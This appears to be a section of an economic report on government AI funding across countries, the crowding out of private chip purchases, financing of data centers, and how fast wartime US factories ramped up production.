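The Energy Department's new supercomputers are hard to classify because they combine public and private money. Friedland (2025) describes plans for nine machines at three national laboratories, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The largest, Solstice at Argonne, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Solstice would equal roughly 250,000 H100s, or about 15 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

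The government used to buy such machines outright. Here, companies pay part of the cost and receive some of the computing time in return. The laboratories did not publish the split, so outsiders cannot tell how much public money is involved. Los Alamos said its two systems depended on "anticipated future funding". The arrangement can bring machines online sooner, but the government controls less of the capacity than the size of the machines suggests.

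The US Department of Energy has also offered land for AI data centers and power plants. In July 2025 it chose four federal sites: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers would pay for the buildings. Free or cheap access to a site with power lines and security may be worth a lot to a developer, but it hardly appears in a budget.

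Headline sums for loans are more misleading because they far exceed the loans' expected cost. The Department of War's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in industries that matter to defence. The department requested $20 billion for the office for fiscal 2027 to support $200 billion of lending that Congress had already authorized. American budget rules record a loan at its expected cost to taxpayers, so $20 billion could support the full $200 billion if officials expected to lose ten cents on each dollar. Only part of the lending would be related to AI.

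Other loans support AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Friedland also describes a programme that gives groups of companies exporting American AI systems priority for government loans and guarantees, which does not directly affect the training of frontier models.

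### Chip subsidies and the Intel stake

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the main American law that pays for AI hardware production, although it covers all kinds of chips. It set aside $39 billion for factory grants, including $5 billion for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2026. The largest awards went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. The factories take years to build, and the Commerce Department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones, so much of the money goes out long after the awards are announced.

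The law also created a tax credit for 25 percent of a chip factory's cost, which Congress raised to 35 percent in July 2025. A company that puts $20 billion into an eligible plant therefore gets $7 billion back. Unlike the grants, the credit has no overall limit, and it may end up costing more. It is economically similar to direct government spending, but lists of government AI spending often leave it out.

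The US government bought about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, but little of that was new money. It used $5.7 billion in grants it had already awarded but not paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Counting both the grants and the stake would therefore inflate the total committed. Taxpayers may earn a return on the shares, but Intel received no more cash than it already expected.

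### China's state funds

China's central government puts money into AI mainly through funds that buy shares. The largest is the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which finances chip companies and their suppliers. It started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases together. The finance ministry provided about 60 billion yuan for a stake of about 17 percent, and six large state-owned banks hold about a third. The rest comes mostly from other state investors, so the state controls almost all of the capital.

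The fund has a life of 15 years, so its capital averages about 23 billion yuan ($3 billion) a year. In January 2025 it helped create a separate AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. Commentators who add the two sums count some of the money twice.

The gap between the announced total and the money budgeted is even wider for the state venture fund. In March 2025 China's planning agency said the fund would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for start-ups in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. When the fund began work that December, the central government supplied 100 billion yuan from special long-term bonds. The rest of the target is supposed to come from local governments, state companies and private investors.

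China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, contains no AI budget. Like earlier plans, it sets aims that ministries and provinces fund from their own budgets. One central aim is the use of AI across the economy. A State Council directive of August 2025 had already called for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

Estimates of total state spending on AI are rough. Bank of America analysts expected China to invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI in 2025, including about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government. The government's portion would be roughly 60 percent of the total and 0.3 percent of GDP. In the United States, by contrast, private companies pay for nearly all AI investment.

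The 400 billion yuan is probably not all ordinary government spending. The central government's entire science and technology budget for 2025 was also about 400 billion yuan, and it had to cover every field from space to medicine. The estimate must therefore include a great deal of investment by local governments, state funds or state-owned companies. Some of these investors expect a commercial return, as private investors elsewhere do.

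A study of Chinese government venture funds gives a much lower figure, an average of about $9 billion a year for AI. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found that these funds invested about $900 billion from 2000 to 2023, nearly a quarter of it in AI-related companies. The average leaves out data centers and includes many early years when AI investment was small, so it doesn't contradict the higher estimate.

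Some support, such as discounted electricity, is not included in either figure. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. The discounts make less efficient hardware cheaper to run without any grant to an AI company.

### Europe

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which combines €150 billion of private pledges with €50 billion of public money, part of it from existing EU programmes. The public share is still large by European standards. The White House estimates that private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 totalled roughly $50 billion in the EU and more than $470 billion in the United States.

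The best-known part is a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU can pay for up to 17 percent of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match that. For equipment costing €4 billion, that means up to €680 million from the EU, the same from national governments, and more than €2.6 billion from private investors if governments contribute no more than that. EU governments adopted the rules in January 2026, almost a year after the announcement.

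Even with the gigafactories, Europe would have far less than the 15 percent of world compute it has in the epilogue of *Europe 2031*. Reaching that share would take 34 gigawatts more than current policy would provide, which would cost about $1.4 trillion at $40 billion a gigawatt. Most of that money would have to come from private companies.

Britain shows that governments can withdraw money they have announced. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because the previous government had not budgeted for them. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million, as part of about £2 billion for AI over several years. Three months later, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. Their pledge, about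 15 times the government's, attracted most of the attention.

### The Gulf, Japan, South Korea and India

Gulf governments invest in AI through companies they own or back. MGX in Abu Dhabi has bought shares in American AI developers and in Stargate, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and AI models. These are equity stakes, and the investors do not publish the yearly AI budgets needed to calculate a share of GDP.

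*Europe 2031* counts announced gigawatt-scale projects totalling 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, 5 GW in India and 4 GW in South Korea, and warns that these projects may be more likely to fail than those in the United States or Europe. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the Emirati projects would cost about $200 billion, more than a third of the country's yearly GDP. The Emirates would need foreign customers and investors to complete them.

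In November 2024, Japan's government planned more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, with about ¥6 trillion in grants and contracts and at least ¥4 trillion in loans, guarantees and share purchases. The largest recipient is Rapidus, a company that aims to make leading-edge chips in Japan. The industry ministry's budget for chips and AI in fiscal 2026 was about ¥1.23 trillion, nearly four times the previous year's.

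South Korea roughly tripled its AI budget in one year. President Lee Jae-myung proposed 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025, and the National Assembly approved nearly all of it. About three-quarters was for training people and building infrastructure, including buying AI chips, and the rest was for spreading AI through industry and public services. A separate growth fund is to invest 150 trillion won over five years in AI, chips and other industries. Half comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, so little of it is government spending.

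India's programme is small by comparison. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. It offers researchers and start-ups cheap access to about 38,000 AI chips.

### Yearly outlay and share of GDP

The following table gives the main commitments as yearly sums, averaged for multi-year programmes. Several rows include chips or drones that have little to do with frontier AI. The American shares for fiscal 2027 assume a GDP of about $33 trillion, based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's statement that its $1.07 trillion defence bill equals 3.22 percent of GDP.

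| Programme | Year | Amount per year | Share of GDP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian AI research and Pentagon AI | Fiscal 2024 | About $5 billion | 0.02% | Mostly appropriated |
| US chip factory grants | Fiscal 2023–26 | $5 billion | 0.02% | Appropriated |
| Pentagon autonomy and AI, mostly drones | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% | Requested |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure and other AI lines | Fiscal 2027 | $48.9 billion | 0.15% | Requested |
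| Genesis Mission, Energy Department | Fiscal 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.001% | Senate draft |
| China, all government AI investment | 2025 | $56 billion | 0.3% | Bank estimate |
| EU InvestAI, public part over five years | From 2025 | $11 billion | 0.05% | Announced |
| UK AI programme | From 2026 | $0.7 billion | 0.02% | Allocated |
| Japan, chips and AI | Fiscal 2026 | $8 billion | 0.2% | Appropriated |
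| South Korea, AI | 2026 | $7 billion | 0.4% | Appropriated |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | Fiscal 2025–26 | $0.2 billion | 0.006% | Budgeted |
| *Manhattan Project* | *Peak year* | | *0.4%* | *Spent* |
| *US defence, Second World War* | *1944* | | *37.8%* | *Spent* |

South Korea is the only country in the table whose approved AI budget matches the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. In dollars, however, its budget equals less than four days of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. Share of GDP measures a country's effort, but how much compute that share buys depends on the size of the economy.

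Even if Congress approved the Pentagon's whole $46 billion request and the department spent it in one year, the United States would reach about two-fifths of the Manhattan share. If the department spread the money over five years, it would spend 0.03 percent of GDP a year, less than a thousandth of the wartime share.

The sums in the table, excluding the unapproved requests for fiscal 2027, add up to roughly $100 billion a year. China accounts for more than half, though the estimate for China probably includes commercial investment by state-owned companies. Private AI investment worldwide was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, so governments were supplying perhaps a tenth as much as companies, and a smaller fraction of the money for frontier models.

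Government funding for AI from 2023 to 2026 is closer to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where private companies pay for the hardware, than to the one in *Situational Awareness*, where Congress appropriates trillions. Even one trillion dollars would be about 20 times what the Pentagon requested for its fiscal 2027 AI budget.

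## Whether public money adds to private AI spending

A government that spends $200 billion on AI rarely raises total AI spending by the full amount. Companies may drop projects that the state now pays for, or lose chips and engineers to the state's higher bids. Economists call this crowding out. It lowers a programme's additionality, the share of its money that adds to the total.

The amount of private spending that public money displaces depends mostly on what companies lack. A small cloud company that has customers, a site and a power connection but no lender would build nothing without help, so public money given to such companies adds almost its full value to total spending.

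When a company like Microsoft has the money but cannot get enough chips, a government order competes with the company's order for the same limited supply. Prices rise, and some of the chips the government buys would otherwise have gone to the company.

Requisition, in which the state takes chips that companies already own, adds no hardware. It can still help a national project, because the leading developers have less than half of the world's AI compute. But the US government would have to pay the owners the market price, and they could spend the money on replacements. A $200 billion requisition might therefore lead to $200 billion of extra orders for scarce chips. Companies that expected a requisition would also have reason to buy less beforehand or to build abroad.

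### A $200 billion order when chips are scarce

The amount of hardware a public order adds depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose private buyers spend $1 trillion a year on AI hardware, roughly the scale of private AI investment in 2026, and the supply elasticity is 0.5. The true elasticity is probably lower over a few months and higher over several years, because new factories take time to build.

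Let P be the price, starting at 1, and Q the amount of hardware, measured in billions of dollars at the old price. Supply follows

Q = 1,000 × P^0.5.

The government now spends $200 billion, and private buyers keep their budgets at $1 trillion. Total spending is price times quantity, so

P × Q = 1,200.

Putting the supply equation into the spending equation gives P^1.5 = 1.2, so the price rises to 1.13 and the quantity to 1,063. The government's $200 billion buys 177 units, while private buyers get 886 units for the same money that used to buy 1,000.

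Of the government's $200 billion, $63 billion pays for extra hardware, $114 billion pays for hardware that private companies would otherwise have bought, and $23 billion covers the higher price. Additionality is 100 percent in dollars, because no company has cut its budget, but less than a third in hardware.

The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. All amounts are in billions of dollars, with hardware valued at the old price.

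| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Extra hardware | Hardware lost to private buyers | Higher price on the state's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 167 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 31 | 141 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 63 | 114 | 23 |
| 1 | 10% | 95 | 87 | 17 |
| 2 | 6% | 129 | 59 | 12 |

If compute was already growing fourfold a year, 6 percent more hardware would bring progress forward by about 16 days. The state would gain far more from controlling chips than from adding to the total supply, because it could give all 177 of its units, a sixth of the year's output, to one project.

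If private buyers still insisted on their original 1,000 units, the government's order would add 151 units, but the price would rise by about a third and companies would have to spend another $325 billion. How much private buying a public order displaces depends partly on how much more private buyers can pay.

### Evidence from research spending

Economists have had more chance to measure crowding out in research than in AI hardware, because governments have paid for research for decades. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) compared industries across the rich countries of the OECD, and firms in France, to test whether private research spending rose or fell after the government paid for more.

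A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The three economists therefore used changes in defence research that they could predict from national defence budgets, which rise and fall for military reasons largely unrelated to an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a rise of roughly 5 percent in private research, an effect known as crowding in. The number of researchers employed also rose, so the money did not go only into higher pay.

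That estimate does not carry over to AI. Because governments were spending only about a tenth as much on AI as companies, applying it mechanically would mean that another $10 billion of public money attracted $50 billion of private money, even though companies were already struggling to get chips. Defence research also lets a firm build new products on what it learned at public expense, which a chip order does not.

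Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by looking at wages. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of trained scientists grows slowly. Using American survey data, he found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientific staff, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The higher wages also raised costs for companies that received no federal money, which displaced some of their research.

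Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay rise, according to Virginia Postrel's *Rerouting the pork barrel*. This supports Goolsbee's explanation, since a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached them too.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The first method compares industries, so it misses a rise in wages that affects all of them at once and may overstate the gain. Supply also responds over time, as students choose better-paid fields. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) criticized American policy for subsidizing the demand for scientists without asking whether the supply could respond. The same criticism applies to AI chips, whose supply depends on even fewer producers.

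### What war production displaced

During the Second World War, the largest American case of public demand competing with private demand, the government deliberately displaced private spending. In April 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated materials, banned most non-essential construction. Private investment fell from about $18 billion in 1941 to about $6 billion in 1943.

Using American data that include the Second World War, the economists Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated that an extra dollar of temporary defence spending raised GDP by 40 to 50 cents in the same year and by 60 to 70 cents over two years. The rest of the dollar came out of other spending, mainly private investment. Rationing and building bans caused part of the wartime fall in private spending, so a programme without such controls might displace less of it.

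Sudden changes in what factories made also reduced productivity. Field (2023) found in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Output still rose because the country used far more labour and capital. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field attributes the decline to the change in products and to shortages of natural rubber and petroleum.

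Field's finding conflicts with the common view that American industry learned lasting lessons from wartime mass production. In a later reply to critics, he argues that most of the learning applied only to particular weapons, which the country soon stopped making. An AI mobilization would probably lose less of its learning this way, since the same chips can run advertising software or train a model. Chip factories that switched from phone processors to AI chips would face a problem closer to the wartime one.

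### How much cash the cloud companies have left

Public money would add more if private buyers were running out of their own money. The largest buyers were close to that point in 2026. Epoch AI reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, had grown by about 23 percent a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

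From January to September, as expected, the five companies spent more on capital projects ($556.9 billion) than they generated in cash ($542.9 billion), according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was their first shortfall since 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over.

In the third quarter, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more cash than it generated, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft generated $18.6 billion more than it spent. These figures come from a Chinese account of the quarterly results, 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. It also reports a forecast by the rating agency S&P that six large companies, the same five and SpaceX, will spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027 and recover by 2029.

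A company that spends all its operating cash can still have enough capital. All five remained profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over the years it is used. They had also cut share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion, and could raise money from investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of securities with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

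Investors were becoming more cautious, however. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent in one day after its October results. S&P changed the outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing uncertainty about its spending and doubts about how much its AI investments would earn, according to Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026). The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures in which the five companies' yearly capital spending rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, against a gain of roughly $340 billion in cash. If investors refused to cover the difference of about $194 billion, the $200 billion public order in the example could replace the missing private money, and most of the public money would be additional.

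So far, late deliveries have held back at least one large buyer more than a lack of money. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four largest cloud companies still planned to spend $720–740 billion that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers.

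Executives at smaller cloud companies see the problem differently. The Information held a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda and described capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. All three companies borrow or raise money to buy chips, so they would gain from cheaper capital. But capital may be their main constraint, since they lack Microsoft's cash and credit rating.

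### Private guarantees for Anthropic's data centers

Anthropic's expansion is a good test of whether a young company can borrow on a large scale without state support. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. When Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt but none on the other $4.5 billion. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for the data centers, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaulted.

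Broadcom therefore already does what supporters of a federal guarantee want the government to do. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unprotected debt pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for at most that 2.75-point gap, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Those rates give a rough estimate of how much hardware a guarantee adds. A company that can pay $25.4 billion a year for five years can borrow $100 billion at 8.5 percent or $107.6 billion at 5.75 percent, so the guarantee raises its purchases by at most about 8 percent. If every buyer received a guarantee, supply elasticity was 0.5 and all the extra borrowing went on hardware, total output would rise by only about 2.5 percent. The rest of the extra spending would go to higher prices.

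A government guarantee adds much more when lenders would otherwise refuse to lend at any interest rate. That could happen after a crash in AI shares, or to a company with no supplier willing to back it. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term, and the Anthropic deals support this. But Broadcom and Google depend on the AI boom, so their promises would be worth least in a crash that made lenders call on them.

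### The debate over federal guarantees

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, withdrew her suggestion of a federal guarantee. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He distinguished these from loan guarantees for American chip factories, which the company had discussed with officials. A few days before Friar's suggestion, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment.

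A tax credit for data centers would cost the Treasury money on every project, including those companies would have built anyway. If all of the $720–740 billion planned for 2026 qualified, a 35 percent credit would cost more than $250 billion. Unless the credit persuaded companies to build much more, most of that money would replace private spending rather than add to it.

In its May 2026 letter to Congress, OpenAI asked instead for a government reserve of compute. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the stock of crude oil that Congress created in 1975 after the Arab oil embargo. The letter gives no sum and includes no request for loan guarantees. OpenAI added that a one-time payment would not be enough, because the government would have to keep replacing the equipment.

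The comparison between a chip reserve and the oil reserve is weak on this point because chips lose much of their value within a few years, while crude oil keeps for decades underground. The government can also fill the oil reserve when oil is cheap and sell in a shortage, but it would be buying chips during a shortage. Lehane's case is stronger as an argument about access, since agencies that handle secrets cannot simply rent commercial capacity in an emergency. A reserve that runs existing models for those agencies could be worth having even if it did not speed up the training of new ones.

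Supporters of guarantees argue that they let a small budget support a large amount of lending, since the government pays only if borrowers default. Past results are mixed. The Energy Department lost most of a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, while Tesla repaid a $465 million loan from another of the department's programmes nine years early. Guarantees for AI would be riskier because a fall in demand for AI would hurt every borrower at once and reduce the value of the chips that secured the loans. Taxpayers would share the losses from a downturn, even though shareholders would keep the profits from a continued boom.

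A government promise to buy can add more to private AI spending than a promise to lend, if it goes to the right companies. Axios points out that AI developers must often pay for capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Suppliers of memory chips and power equipment take a similar risk when they build factories that may open after the boom has ended. A government could remove some of that risk by agreeing to buy part of the output for several years. The US government made a similar commitment in July 2020, when it ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion before regulators had approved it.

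If such contracts raised the supply elasticity from 0.5 to 2, the $200 billion order in the example would add $129 billion of hardware instead of $63 billion. The contracts would add nothing if private customers were already offering suppliers long-term deals on the same terms, and the government might end up with equipment that nobody needed. They would also take years to work, so a government that wanted more compute within months would have to compete for chips that already had buyers.

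Refusing to guarantee loans in advance may not stop lenders from expecting a rescue. Later in November 2025, after ruling out a federal bailout, David Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that the country could not afford to go backwards. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less for risky loans, as they would with a formal guarantee, but the government will have set no limit on its losses and received no fee or shares in return.

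## How fast factories ramped up in wartime

How much a large government order adds to output depends on how quickly factories can expand. The largest American example is from 1940 to 1945, when the government ordered far more aircraft, ships and materials than industry had ever produced.

| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 | 45,377 (to August) |
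| Heavy bombers | 61 | 318 | 2,615 | 9,524 | 15,173 | 4,199 (to August) |
| B-24 bombers finished at Willow Run | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 |
| Merchant ships, million tons | Under 1 | About 1 | 8 | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Synthetic rubber, thousand tons | 3 | 8 | 22 | 230 | 760 | 820 |

The aircraft figures come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the service's statistical digest for the war, and include some planes that Canadian factories built with American money. The shipping row gives deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry. Liberty ships, a single cargo design, make up more than half of that tonnage. The table leaves out the Manhattan Project's uranium and plutonium plants, which produced only small quantities before 1945.

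### Aircraft

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. Factories delivered 450 that month. They reached Roosevelt's rate in August 1942, 27 months later, and monthly output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944.

The American aircraft industry had a head start. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered about 6,000 American aircraft and paid to extend factories, and manufacturers had begun designing nearly every model later built in large numbers. Even so, Field points out that only one in 12 wartime aircraft was complete when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

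Aircraft deliveries grew 3.2-fold in 1941, 2.5-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. Output grew faster when measured by weight, because the average plane became heavier. By that measure it rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, or about 2.3-fold a year.

The best-known new factory was Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which built the B-24 heavy bomber. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after its first contract for bomber parts, according to an account from the Ann Arbor District Library. The plant needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into parts, which was as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. By the end of 1942, 20 months after groundbreaking, it had delivered 24 bombers.

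Ford had planned its line around a fixed design, but the bomber's design kept changing. Each change required slow, expensive work on the line, and critics began calling the plant "Will it Run", as The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts. But by March 1944 the plant was building a B-24 every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The museum's total for the plant is 8,685 bombers, compared with 6,792 in the Army's figures. The difference is probably the bombers that Ford shipped as kits for other factories to assemble, which The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* describes.

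Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, expanded its existing factory in San Diego. That plant delivered 1,123 B-24s in 1942, and Willow Run did not overtake it until 1944. Over the whole war, the two plants finished almost the same number.

General Motors converted a car assembly plant at Linden, New Jersey, after civilian car production stopped in early 1942. The plant delivered 23 Navy fighters that year, 1,437 in 1943 and 3,130 in 1944. It started almost a year after Willow Run but delivered more aircraft in 1943. This comparison overstates the advantage of converting a plant, because fighters are much smaller than the four-engined bombers built at Willow Run, and General Motors was copying a plane that another company already made.

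A new type of aircraft took longest to ramp up. The Army ordered prototypes of the B-29, a much larger bomber, in the summer of 1940, but monthly deliveries did not exceed 100 until September 1944.

### Liberty ships

Merchant shipbuilding grew faster than aircraft production, rising about sevenfold in 1942 and 2.4-fold in 1943. It also started from almost nothing, because American yards had built few ocean-going cargo ships between the wars. Existing yards could not meet the need, so industry added capacity in several waves, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*. The government paid for the new yards and gave some of the largest to Henry Kaiser, a dam builder with little shipbuilding experience.

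Roosevelt announced the emergency shipbuilding programme in January 1941, and the first Liberty ship was ready at the end of December, about eight months after its builders laid the keel. By 1943 the average construction time was about six weeks.

The design of Liberty ships made fast production possible. They used an old type of steam engine that many firms could make, which left scarce turbines for the Navy. Builders welded the hulls instead of riveting them and made large sections away from the slipway, so several crews could work on one ship at once. A worker could learn a single welding task in weeks, whereas a traditional shipbuilder needed years of training.

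Steel supply eventually limited shipbuilding. In July 1942 the government cancelled a huge Liberty ship yard that Andrew Higgins was already building in New Orleans, because the country did not have enough steel plate to supply it. American yards built a total of 2,708 Liberty ships.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. American companies had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, most of it special types unsuitable for tyres. The government, which had planned a small programme before Pearl Harbor, raised the target to 400,000 tons a year and soon doubled that.

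The government then built some 50 plants and leased them to rubber, oil and chemical companies, which shared patents and adopted one standard recipe. Almost all of this capacity was new, but existing industry helped with a key ingredient, butadiene, which chemical plants could make from alcohol or petroleum. Whisky distillers switched to industrial alcohol in late 1942, and most butadiene in 1943 was made from alcohol while many of the petroleum-based plants were still under construction.

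Output from the rubber factories rose about tenfold in 1943. By 1944, about two years after the government set its larger targets, they were making roughly as much rubber as the whole country had used in 1941.

### Uranium and plutonium

No existing factory could make the material for an atomic bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the type that a bomb needs, and the two main types are chemically identical. The government built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that used three methods to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. It also built nuclear reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium.

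Work on Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant began in February 1943. The plant used large magnets to bend beams of uranium, which separated the lighter atoms from the heavier ones because heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve. The first unit ran that November, but the operators had to shut it down and rebuild its faulty magnets. A second plant, which pushed uranium gas through fine barriers thousands of times, began working only in early 1945. By then, engineers had built a third plant in about three months to supply the others with slightly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge had enough enriched uranium for one bomb in July 1945, 29 months after construction started.

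Engineers built the first reactor at Hanford in about 11 months and started it in September 1944. Within hours it began to shut down, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons the reaction needs. DuPont had insisted on room for about 500 extra fuel tubes, and filling them solved the problem. Without that margin, the project might have had to redesign the reactor.

The Manhattan Project relied on established companies to build, equip and run its new factories. DuPont built and ran Hanford, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the electromagnetic plant, and Chrysler made equipment in Detroit for the gas plant. These companies supplied managers and engineers who already knew how to organise a large factory. The project also saved time by building several kinds of plant before anyone knew which would work, something few private companies would do with their own money.

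### Why output rose

Standard designs let several factories make the same product and let inexperienced workers repeat a few simple tasks. Aircraft designs were hard to keep standard while the enemy was improving its own planes. The Army and Navy eventually accepted standard models from the factories and sent many planes to separate modification centers for changes. This kept production lines moving, but work at the centers was very inefficient.

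Converting civilian plants gave the government buildings, trained managers and workers, but fewer useful machines than one might expect. When Ford prepared to make aircraft engines at its main plant near Detroit, it already had only about a tenth of the tools it needed. New machine tools were therefore a common bottleneck, even for companies that already had a factory.

When everything was scarce, which programmes advanced depended on their priority for materials. At first, the government gave top ratings to so many orders that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery. From 1943 it instead allocated the available steel, copper and aluminium to its agencies, which divided them among contractors. The Manhattan Project received the highest rating, and because copper was short it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. Synthetic rubber, aviation fuel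 and escort ships all needed the same valves and pumps, so speeding up one could delay the others.

Guaranteed purchases removed the risk that customers would disappear. The government usually paid an aircraft maker's costs plus a fixed fee, and it paid for so many new factories that it owned about 90 percent of the industry's capacity by the end of the war. In 1940 officials chose contractors by 12 criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used only three: fast delivery, keeping the best plants for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*).

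Contractors had little direct reason to cut costs, though a good record could bring more orders. The government reopened contracts to recover excessive profits, which saved it about $3 billion.

### How much came from experience

Workers and managers improve with practice. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time a factory doubles the total number it has made. Economists call this Wright's law, or the learning curve, and policymakers often cite it as a reason to buy a new technology early.

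The difficulty is that costs may also fall for other reasons while production grows. Lafond and his co-authors write the cost of a product as

**cost = c₀ × Z⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵃᵗ,**

where Z is the total number made so far and t is time in years. The number b measures the effect of experience, and a measures improvement that would happen anyway.

Suppose production grows at a steady rate d, so that Z also grows at about that rate. Each year, the logarithm of cost falls by a + bd and the logarithm of Z rises by d. Anyone who ignores the time trend will therefore estimate the effect of experience as b + a/d instead of b. If a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and d = 0.5 (output growing by 65 percent a year), the estimate is 0.4, twice the true value. A government using this estimate would expect doubling total production to cut costs by 24 percent, but it would cut them by only 13 percent.

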